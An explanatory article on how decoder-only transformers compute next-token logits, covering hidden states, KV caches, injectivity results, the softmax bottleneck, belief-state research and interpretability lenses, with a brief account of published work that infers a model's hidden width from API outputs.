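# Where a transformer computes its next token: hidden states, logits and the decoding step

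## How a transformer produces one token

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a document, it scores every candidate for the next word or word fragment. Software around the model picks one candidate, appends it to the document and runs the model again. Chatbots and coding agents write this way, and nearly all of them use the transformer, a neural network design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. The original transformer had two halves, one that processed a source text and one that generated its translation. Today's chat models keep only the second half, the decoder, so they are called decoder-only transformers.

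A transformer computes thousands of intermediate numbers for each token in a prompt, but one run outputs only a ranking of candidates for the next token. Researchers want to know whether the intermediate numbers also carry information about later text, such as how a sentence will end, which rhyme a couplet will use, or whether an answer will be correct. Judging the evidence requires knowing where in the network each number is computed, because later runs can use only some of them.

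### Tokens and the grid

A tokenizer, which is separate from the network, splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. We can assume that the prompt "The moth flew into the" becomes five tokens, one per word. GPT-2-small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a standard test case, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) gives formulas for every operation in such a network and is the source of the GPT-2-small sizes below.

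The network first replaces each token number with a vector, a list of 768 numbers learned for that token during training. The table of these vectors is called the embedding matrix. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the sequence. At position 5, the sum encodes that the token is "the" and that it is fifth, but nothing yet about a moth.

Twelve layers follow, each of which takes in and returns one vector of 768 numbers per position. The vectors form a grid, with the five positions side by side and the layers stacked above them. The vector in each cell is a hidden state, the column of cells above one token is that position's residual stream, and one forward pass fills the grid. Counting the embeddings as layer 0, this prompt fills 5 × 13 = 65 cells. Current models have many more layers. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July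 2026, has 93, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

### Inside a layer

Every layer does two things in turn. An attention step brings information from earlier positions into each column, and a feed-forward step then works on each column by itself. Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and LN for layer normalisation, which recentres a vector, rescales it to a standard size and applies a learned gain and offset. Then

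$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\!\left(\mathrm{LN}(h_1^{(\ell-1)}),\dots,\mathrm{LN}(h_i^{(\ell-1)})\right)$$

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{FFN}^{(\ell)}\!\left(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)})\right)$$

The plus signs mean that both steps add to the vector instead of overwriting it. Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

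Attention works through three vectors per position. The layer multiplies each normalised hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including $i$, divides by the square root of the key length $d_k$, and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

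$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad \mathrm{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example with the tokens "refund", "order" and "please". The query at "please" is (1, 0) and the three keys are (0.5, 0), (1.0, 0) and (0.2, 0), so the raw matches are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2. Dividing these by √2 and converting them to weights gives "refund" about 31%, "order" 44% and "please" 25%. The vector that attention adds at "please" therefore comes mostly from the two words before it. In the same way, attention adds information about a moth to the column above the final "the". GPT-2-small runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. Each head has its own matrices and uses keys and values of 64 numbers, and another matrix maps the heads' joined results back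 into the stream.

Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The network sets the match score for every later position to minus infinity, which becomes a weight of exactly zero.

Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues point out in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) that attention is also the only operation that links tokens. Normalisation, the feed-forward step and the additions all treat each column separately. If "moth" affects the scores for the sixth word, it must do so through attention at some layer.

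Information can move between columns only at the same layer, though. Attention at layer 10 reads only what the earlier columns held on entering layer 10. Suppose layer 9 is the first to represent, in the column above "moth", that these insects fly toward lamps. In the column above the final "the", layer 10 is the first that can use this, and only three layers of computation remain from there. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist describes the resulting trade-off in *information flow in transformers*. Later layers read more heavily processed material but have less computation left to use it.

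The restriction exists for training, where the whole text is known beforehand and the hardware can fill all columns at once, one layer at a time. If layer 1 at position 5 could read layer 12 at position 2, it would have to wait until that layer had been computed. The restriction looks wasteful during generation, when the upper cells of earlier columns are already full.

The feed-forward step holds about two thirds of GPT-2-small's parameters outside the embeddings. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to 768. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) relays a useful reading of this arithmetic as a lookup, in which each of the 3,072 units responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to how strongly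 it responds.

Some recent models change the single additive stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) widens it into parallel streams that mix through learned matrices (manifold-constrained hyper-connections), and Kimi K3, as Raschka describes it, weights the outputs of earlier layers by an attention score. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not transfer directly to such models, so results from GPT-2 or Llama need rechecking in these models.

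### From the last hidden state to a pick

After layer 12 the network has five vectors in its top row. To continue the prompt it needs only the last one, above the final "the". (In training all five count, because the training procedure compares each position's prediction with the word that actually came next.) The network normalises this vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one vector of 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 vocabulary tokens:

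$$z = \mathrm{LN}_f\!\left(h_n^{(L)}\right) W_U$$

Each token in the vocabulary gets a score, called a logit, which is the dot product of the final vector and that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. GPT-2 reuses its embedding table as this matrix, so the same 768 numbers represent "night" as an input and as an output. Other models learn two separate tables.

In a small example with two numbers per vector and a vocabulary of four tokens, let the normalised final vector be (1.0, 0.5). Softmax, which also produced the attention weights, turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, here 22.90.

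| Token | Unembedding row | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| night | (2, 1) | 1.0 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 | 12.18 | .53 |
| light | (1, 2) | 1.0 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0 | 7.39 | .32 |
| day | (1, 0) | 1.0 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.0 | 2.72 | .12 |
| cat | (−1, 1) | 1.0 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 | 0.61 | .03 |

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, notes that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logit for "night" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "light", which makes "night" $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as likely.

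Because the stream is a running sum, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as the sum of contributions from every attention head, every feed-forward step and the original embedding. If one head in the toy model had added (0.4, 0) to the final vector, it would have contributed 0.8 to the logit for "night", 0.4 each to those for "light" and "day", and −0.4 to that for "cat". This breakdown is exact only if one treats the scale factor in the final normalisation as a constant, since that factor depends on all the contributions together.

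The network's final output is the logits. A separate decoding step then picks one token, either the highest-scoring one or a random draw according to the probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the two parts separate cleanly, because the forward pass gives the same logits every time if the weights, the input and the numerical conditions are fixed, and chance enters only with the draw. Suppose the decoding step picks "night" here.

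### What survives into the next pass

The software appends "night" to the text and runs the model again on "The moth flew into the night" to get the next token. This repeats until the model emits a stop token or the text reaches a length limit.

The second run adds a sixth column to the grid and only needs to compute that one. No position uses information from a later one, so the first five columns would come out exactly as before, as Pakniyat proves layer by layer. Inference software therefore saves what a new column will need from the old ones, their keys and values at every layer, in a key-value cache. Laus and colleagues divide the work into two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In the decode phase, each pass computes one new column, reads the cache at every layer and adds the new column's own keys and values.

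The cache is large. For each token, GPT-2-small stores 768 numbers for keys and 768 for values in each of its twelve layers, or 18,432 in total. Meta's Llama-3-70B stores about a third of a megabyte per token, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), even though each group of eight query heads shares one set of keys and values. The software writes each entry once and reads it at every later step.

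Two things carry over from one pass to the next, the chosen token (a single vocabulary number) and the key-value cache. Pakniyat shows that together they fully determine the next logits.

Each layer computes its attention keys and values from the hidden state that enters it, so in a 12-layer model, layer 12 computes them from the output of layer 11. No attention step uses the output of layer 12. At the last position, the unembedding matrix converts that output into logits, and the software then discards it. Whatever layer 12 adds to the hidden state can therefore influence later text only through the token it helps select.

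Layer 1 computes its keys and values from the embeddings, which encode only a token and its position. If the network works out something at the final "the" about words that will come after "night", later passes can use it only through the keys and values of layers 2 to 12, which are computed from the outputs of layers 1 to 11. The output of layer 12 is discarded, but it equals the output of layer 11 plus two more terms, so much of what one could read from it probably has a cached counterpart one layer down.

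The tokens determine everything in the cache. Deleting it and rerunning the model on all six tokens produces the same keys, values and logits, apart from rounding differences. The cache stores results from earlier columns, which later columns can use without recomputing them. Asking whether a model has prepared for later text means asking whether any of these results concern that text.

Newer designs change the cache more than they change this route. DeepSeek-AI reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's cache at a million tokens is a tenth the size of its predecessor V3.2's. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a recurrent state of fixed size. In those layers, a new column reads a running summary of the text so far, which holds no separate record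 of "moth" for an experimenter to inspect or replace.

### Next token or later text, decodable or used

"Night" was the imminent token, the next one to appear. The continuation is everything the model goes on to write, which might be "night, and a bat followed it". The logits cover only the imminent token. A language model does imply a probability for every possible continuation, which, as Aboulalaâ explains, is the product of the next-token probabilities along it. But each factor after the first takes another forward pass, with the earlier tokens already in place. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of 20 tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000, and no stage of a single pass lists them. Any information about the bat must be in the hidden states in some less explicit form. *Future Lens* (2023) measured how well one hidden state at position $T$ predicts the token at position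 $T+N$.

A single hidden state can contribute to both the next token and later ones. The state above the final "the" at layer 8 feeds into the scores for the sixth word, and it also supplies keys and values that every later column can read. States in the top row contribute only to the next token. The Anthropic researchers used a technique that turns each layer's hidden states into ranked lists of words. Consistent with this wiring, they found abstract concepts in the middle layers and representations closer to the imminent output in the final ones.

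A property can also be decodable from a hidden state without the model using it. Suppose someone trains a probe, a small separate model, to predict from the state above the final "the" whether the word "bat" will appear in the next ten words, and the probe does well. It may succeed because the state carries the word "moth" and the probe has learned that texts about moths often mention bats. When the network later writes "bat", it may get there by reading "moth" afresh from the cache, without using the information the probe found. To show that the model uses a state, an experimenter has to change it and see how the later words change, for instance by swapping in the state from a run on a different prompt, a method called activation patching.

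A hidden state can contain information about later tokens without directly influencing them. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on web text, compressed its hidden states into discrete codes, and estimated how much information the prompt's codes shared with the codes for the states behind each generated token. The last layer's states were the most informative about both the next token and later ones. In a standard transformer, however, no later pass reads the last layer's output. That output may be the best place to read information about later tokens, but a pass can influence those tokens only through the token chosen or the states cached below that output.

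## What the mathematics says each stage can carry

Some limits on what a hidden state can contain follow from the architecture alone. Before the decoding step, a transformer computes a fixed function of the prompt, so the hidden states for "The moth flew into the" can contain no information about later text beyond what those five tokens determine. If the decoding step always picks the highest-scoring token, the prompt determines the whole continuation. If it samples at random, the prompt determines only how probable each continuation is, and no hidden state can contain the result of a draw that has not yet been made.

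So the layers cannot add information about the bat. They can only make it easier to read out.

### Present in a state, or readable from it

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. By the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no computation on $X$ can increase its mutual information with $Y$. If $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ is whether "bat" appears in the next ten words, then the prompt has at least as much mutual information with $Y$ as any layer's hidden states do, so the measure is useless for comparing layers.

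Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, trace the problem to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. An intercepted encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code. An analyst who cannot break it learns nothing. Their remedy is to fix a set $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the observer may use and to measure how much $X$ helps the best of them:

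$$\text{usable information}=\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log p_f(y)\big]-\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log p_f(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $p_f(y\mid x)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the true outcome $y$ given $x$, and $p_f(y)$ is the probability it assigns without $x$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this usable information equals mutual information. If it contains only linear functions with a fixed Gaussian error, it equals the variance of $Y$ times $R^2$, the share of that variance that a linear regression on $X$ explains.

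Suppose a prompt contains two random bits and the model will answer "yes" exactly when they differ. The bits determine the answer, so the mutual information between them and the answer is 1 bit. Now suppose an observer can use only logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it to a probability. No choice of weights on the raw bits gives a lower average log loss than always predicting 50%, so the usable information is 0 bits. If a layer computes whether the bits differ and writes the result as a single number, the same observer gets 1 bit of usable information from it.

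Whether a layer "contains" information about later text therefore depends on the class of probes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also uses a conditional version, which measures what one variable reveals about $Y$ beyond a second variable. That version suits planning questions better, since a probe that predicts "bat" is more interesting if it beats a probe given only the word "moth".

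*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different final hidden states at the last position. Mutual information with the prompt therefore almost surely doesn't fall through the layers, although normalisation and attention averaging look as if they might lose part of the prompt.

Their proof treats the squared distance between the states of any two prompts as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. To rule out the first case, they construct one choice of weights that gives the prompts different states. If the prompts differ in their last token, they freeze the layers and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ only earlier,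 they set one attention head to copy the first mismatched token to the last position. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore give both prompts the same state with probability zero. Gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1 cannot map a region of positive volume to one with no volume, so the probability stays zero after training.

The proof needs smooth activation functions, and collisions are easy to build by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models and found none across 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of states was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth. They also found none after rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025)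 reports no collisions at any layer of LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even with the hidden states rounded to 8 bits.

The theorem treats hidden states as exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which take 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes up to 17 bits, so a state can hold about 3,900 arbitrary tokens. The model accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so on real hardware some long prompts must share a final state. Most of these prompts would be gibberish, and a random search would almost never find a pair.

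According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the problem of recovering a prompt from hidden states has a single correct answer, and the difficulty lies in computing it. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2-small, in 28 seconds on average, by testing candidate tokens one position at a time. Their method needs the hidden states at every position, and they leave recovery from the last state alone to future work.

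Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. For planning, it matters more that a probe can succeed without revealing anything about what the network has computed. A probe powerful enough to reconstruct the prompt and rerun the model on it could predict anything the prompt determines, from almost any layer. Simple probes are more informative because they cannot do that computation themselves.

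### What the last step keeps

Between the top hidden state and the probabilities stand three operations: the final normalisation, the unembedding matrix and softmax. Each loses very little.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Two states come out identical (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) if one is a positive multiple of the other plus the same constant in every entry. The operation therefore removes two of the state's 768 degrees of freedom, its mean and its scale. Many newer models use root-mean-square normalisation, which skips the mean. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes the effect geometrically as the state keeping its direction but losing its length, which places all states on a sphere and all logit vectors on an ellipse.

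The unembedding matrix then turns 768 numbers into 50,257. Given the logits, the normalised state $\hat h$ is the solution of 50,257 equations in 768 unknowns, and if the matrix has full rank that solution is unique:

$$\hat h = z\,W_U^{\top}\left(W_U W_U^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

Softmax discards only a constant added to every logit. This rarely matters, as the four-word example from the previous section illustrates. If the final vector in that example is $(x, y)$, the logits of "night" and "light" are $2x+y$ and $x+2y$. Their difference, $x-y$, equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two words' probabilities, which is 0.5. Comparing "night" with "day" in the same way gives $x+y=1.5$, so three probabilities are enough to recover the vector (1.0, 0.5). Softmax would hide part of the state only if moving the state in some direction changed every logit by the same amount.

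Real matrices come close to full rank but do not always reach it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2-small's logits vary in only 757 of a possible 768 dimensions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traced this to the unembedding matrix, which shrinks roughly a dozen directions almost to zero. Some neurons write to these directions, which affects the logits mainly by changing the normalisation's scale factor.

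*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the injectivity proof to this last step by also choosing unembedding rows that give the two prompts different top tokens. Under the same conditions, two different prompts almost surely give different next-token distributions, so the complete list of probabilities also identifies the prompt, though the probabilities may differ only many decimal places down.

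A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, and usually much less, while the hidden state it is computed from takes 65,536 bits to store. In the four-word example, the draw has an entropy of about 1.5 bits, and that randomness comes from the sampling, not the prompt. Any detail that exists only in the top layer is lost when the token is chosen.

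### The softmax bottleneck

The projection also limits what a model can express. Every logit vector that GPT-2-small can produce, for any prompt, lies in the same subspace of at most 768 dimensions, within a space of 50,257 dimensions. A matrix whose rows are the logits for many prompts therefore has rank at most 768. Because of this limit, which researchers call the softmax bottleneck, the model cannot produce some next-token distributions, whatever its layers compute.

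Suppose the four-word vocabulary gained a fifth token, "dusk", with the unembedding row (1, 1). That row is the average of the rows for "light" and "day", so the score of "dusk" would always be halfway between theirs. A rule that picks the highest score could therefore pick "dusk" only in a tie. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) note in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that this can happen to any token whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the others.

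The hidden state's limited dimension constrains the full probability distribution, including the long tail, much more than the probability of the most likely token. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that even two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision and for any vocabulary size. If the vocabulary's vectors are spread around a circle, a state that points at one of them gives that token the top score, and a longer state gives it a higher probability.

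*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) tested how much this bottleneck limits a model on real text. It compared a model of 2.8 billion parameters and width 2,560 with the best approximation of the same rank to the next-token distributions counted in the training data. On the sample it used, the approximation fitted those distributions well and the trained model fitted them less well, so something other than the bottleneck was limiting the model. Whether that holds for much larger samples is an open question.

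Because the rank of the logits equals the width of the state, the width can be measured from outside the network. Carlini and colleagues sent a model more random prompts than the model could have dimensions and stacked the logits into a matrix. They then looked for the point where the matrix's singular values (the strengths of its independent directions) fall to rounding noise. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 2,048 dimensions, the drop came at 2,047. The same method gave 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage. Finlayson and colleagues found the drop for gpt-3.5-turbo between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed a true width of 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs can only inflate the count.

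After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then estimated the width using only the probability of each emitted token. The researchers sampled repeatedly from strange prompts until the same tokens had appeared under every prompt, then used those tokens' probabilities to fill in a smaller matrix. Across 32 open models, their estimates were off by 23% on average and exact for four.

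### Two sentences with the same next token

These results concern a single step and don't settle whether the network computes anything about later tokens before it needs to. A very small language is enough to show why.

Let the language have two equally common sentences, "a x b" and "c x d". After "a" the next token is certainly "x", and after "c" it is also certainly "x". An ideal model gives the same prediction in both cases, although one sentence will end in "b" and the other in "d". (A trained network's two predictions would still differ very slightly, by the result of Hu and colleagues.)

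A recurrent network, an older design, reads one token at a time and keeps a single running state. Once it has moved on to "x", that state is its only record of the first token, so the state must distinguish "a" from "c" even while the predictions are the same. In a transformer, attention in the column above "x" can read the first token's key and value directly, and the remaining layers can then turn "a" into "b" or "c" into "d", so the column above "a" need not compute anything about "b".

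Now extend the sentences to "a x y b" and "c x y d". In the column above "x", the next token is "y" in both cases. A recurrent network still has to carry the difference between "a" and "c" through this position. The transformer's column doesn't have to, because the column above "y" can attend to the first token directly. By injectivity, the two states above "x" will still differ a little. Training determines whether a simple probe could read that difference and whether any later column uses it.

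Early work would give the model room for more computation, but not for a longer chain of steps, since any path from the first token to the logits of a 12-layer model passes through at most twelve layers, whichever columns it crosses. If finding "b" required many separate lookups, the column above "a" could do some of them in its own feed-forward steps and leave the later column less to do. This would take up space in a state that also has to produce "x". How training balances the two uses depends on the gradient that flows back from later losses to earlier columns, and no theorem determines the outcome for a real model.

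### Belief states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked at what training produces in languages whose futures they could calculate exactly. A hidden Markov model generated each language. This is a machine with a few internal states that emits a token every time it moves from one state to another. An observer who knows the machine but sees only its tokens can do no better than hold a probability for each internal state. That list of probabilities is the belief state, and it fixes the probability of every possible future. If $\eta$ is the current belief and $T^{(x)}$ the matrix of probabilities of emitting token $x$ while moving between each pair of states, then seeing $x$ changes the belief to

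$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities sum to one.

One example is a machine that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who joins partway through does not know where in the cycle the machine is.

| Tokens seen so far | Belief that the machine is about to emit 0 / 1 / a random bit | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after it is 0 |
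|---|---|---|---|
| none | ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | ½ | ½ |
| 1, 0 | ½ / ½ / 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| 0, 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | ½ | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after it, as in the "a x b" problem. This gives a test. If a transformer's hidden states distinguish such beliefs, they contain more information than the next-token prediction requires.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two such processes and used linear regression to predict the true belief from the hidden states. In Xu and colleagues' terms, they measured information usable by a linear observer. The first process, Mess3, has three internal states and three tokens, and its possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The regression recovered this pattern from a plane within the 64-dimensional final state. The pattern emerged gradually over training and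 still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. It collapsed to a point when they shuffled which belief went with which input. But in Mess3, different beliefs also give different next-token predictions, so a network that represents only the next token could produce the same result.

The second process, which is more telling, repeatedly emits two random bits and then 1 if they differ or 0 if they match. Its observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Here the regression failed on the final layer and on every other layer alone, but it succeeded on the states of all layers joined into one long vector. Distances between the recovered beliefs then matched distances between the true ones with an $R^2$ of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. So the network kept distinctions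 that the next token did not need, spread across its layers. The final layer had dropped them, which it can do without making its next-token predictions worse. This is weaker evidence than success on a single layer would have been, because a longer vector gives the regression more to fit with.

The theory behind the experiment is firmest for recurrent networks. An older result implies that a recurrent network with the best possible next-token predictions must hold everything about the past that bears on the future. Shai and colleagues offer the transformer version as a hypothesis that their data support. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a follow-up that interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs, presents this hypothesis as a requirement that Shai and colleagues had shown to hold. That goes too far,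 because a transformer can reread its earlier tokens. Transformers also need not represent beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one with hand-set weights that solves the two-bit task perfectly without a linear representation, so the linear pattern reflects what gradient descent finds. They did not test whether the network uses the beliefs they decoded.

These processes are much simpler than English. They have three to five internal states and two or three tokens, and their statistics never change over time. A generator of natural language would need far more internal states than a residual stream has dimensions, so a language model could represent beliefs about those states only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues leave open what information this compression would preserve.

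Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied the same issue in real language models using only the models' outputs. They built a large table with a row for each opening passage and a column for each pairing of a possible next passage with a token that might follow it. Each entry was the model's logit for that token after the opening and the next passage. If such a table has rank 100, then 100 numbers per opening are enough to reproduce the model's logits after every one of those next passages.

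The tables, with up to 10,000 openings and as many passages, were close to low rank, and the approximation error followed nearly the same power law as the tables grew. The softmax bottleneck does not imply this, because it limits only predictions one step ahead. The structure was absent at the start of training but appeared early. Golowich and colleagues generated coherent continuations of a prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated, partly nonsensical prompts. They also proved that exactly low-rank tables come from models that update a short state vector with a matrix that depends on each new token, much as one updates a belief on new evidence.

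A short summary of the past is therefore very useful for predicting what OLMo-7b, one of the open models tested, will write several tokens later. The method uses only the model's outputs, so it cannot locate that summary in any hidden state. A transformer that attended to the opening again at every step could produce the same table.

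## How a prediction forms from layer to layer

Golowich and colleagues worked only from a model's outputs. To look inside the network, researchers use a lens, a method that converts the hidden state at one layer and position into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The three best-known lenses all finish with the model's own last steps, the final normalisation $\mathrm{LN}_f$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, but differ in what they do to the hidden state first.

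### Three lenses

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*, does nothing to it. For a hidden state $h$ after layer $\ell$, the scores are

$$z=\mathrm{LN}_f(h)\,W_U$$

Every layer adds its output to the stream, so this formula treats all the layers after $\ell$ as if they added zero. The post applied it to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, while the model processed part of an abstract about GPT-3. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. The next layers gave words of the right general type, and by the middle layers the model's eventual choice was usually among the top candidates. After "an aut", the lens first gave "oreceptor" and later "oregressive".

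The architecture doesn't guarantee such results. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the lens would then output gibberish. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer only adds to the stream, so keeping the same coordinates is easier than changing them. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

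The logit lens works less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word in more than half the layers was often just the input token. The lens was also biased. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average probabilities for the vocabulary were 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own averages in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. By the same measure, the average outputs of a small and a large Pythia model are only 0.0068 bits apart.

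Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

$$z=\mathrm{LN}_f(h\,A_\ell+b_\ell)\,W_U$$

The constant $b_\ell$ approximates what the later layers add on average, which need not be zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues included it because the directions in which hidden states vary most drift steadily with depth. Training freezes the model and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the lens's next-token probabilities are as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the model's final ones. Training does not use the true next word, so it does not reward the lens for learning things about the text that the model has not learned.

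The four-word vocabulary from earlier shows what the matrix does. Suppose layer 6 stores its two numbers in the opposite order from the last layer, so that (0.5, 1.0) in layer 6 corresponds to (1.0, 0.5) in the last layer. The logit lens (leaving out normalisation) gives "night" a logit of 2.0 and "light" 2.5, which ranks the wrong word first. A tuned lens whose matrix swaps the two numbers ranks "night" first again.

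The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, relies on cause and effect instead of prediction. Add a small vector to the hidden state at position $i$ and layer $\ell$, and the last layer's states shift at position $i$ and at every later position $j$. For a small enough change the shift is proportional to it, and the matrix of proportions is called the Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over source positions, over present and later target positions, and over a thousand prompts:

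$$J_\ell=\mathbb E_{\,i,\;j\ge i,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(\ell)}}\right],\qquad z=\mathrm{LN}_f(h\,J_\ell)\,W_U$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The averaging is meant to remove effects a state has in only one particular context and keep its general tendency to make the model write certain words. Because later positions also count, a highly ranked word may be one that the state promotes now or later. The definitions of the other two lenses don't include later text.

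### Why they disagree in early layers

The logit and Jacobian lenses agree closely in the last several layers, where little computation remains to correct for, but diverge in earlier layers. *J-Space* (2026), a worked example on Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, compares the two on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue it, the model must first identify the animal as a spider. With the logit lens, the middle layers give "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26 of 34, and "eight" follows at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" overtake it.

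*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts like this one. Its training rewards the use of any direction in the state that correlates with the final prediction, and does not reward it for showing "spider", a word the model is not about to write. The Anthropic researchers find the tuned lens less useful than even the plain logit lens for inspecting intermediate steps. They were comparing it with their own method, but the objection follows from the training objective and doesn't depend on their experiments. The objection matters less to someone who only wants to know how early the next token becomes predictable. Belrose and colleagues also have causal evidence for the tuned lens, having found that the directions that most influenced its output tended to influence the model's output strongly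 too.

The Jacobian lens has its own trouble with early layers. In roughly the first third of the network its word lists are mostly noise. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, trace this to two approximations. The lens replaces all the remaining layers, which are nonlinear, with a single matrix. It also builds that matrix from average slopes, which give the best straight-line fit only if the hidden states follow a bell curve. For a single number $h$ and a later computation $f$, the theorem they rely on says that for bell-shaped $h$

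$$\mathbb E[f'(h)]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}$$

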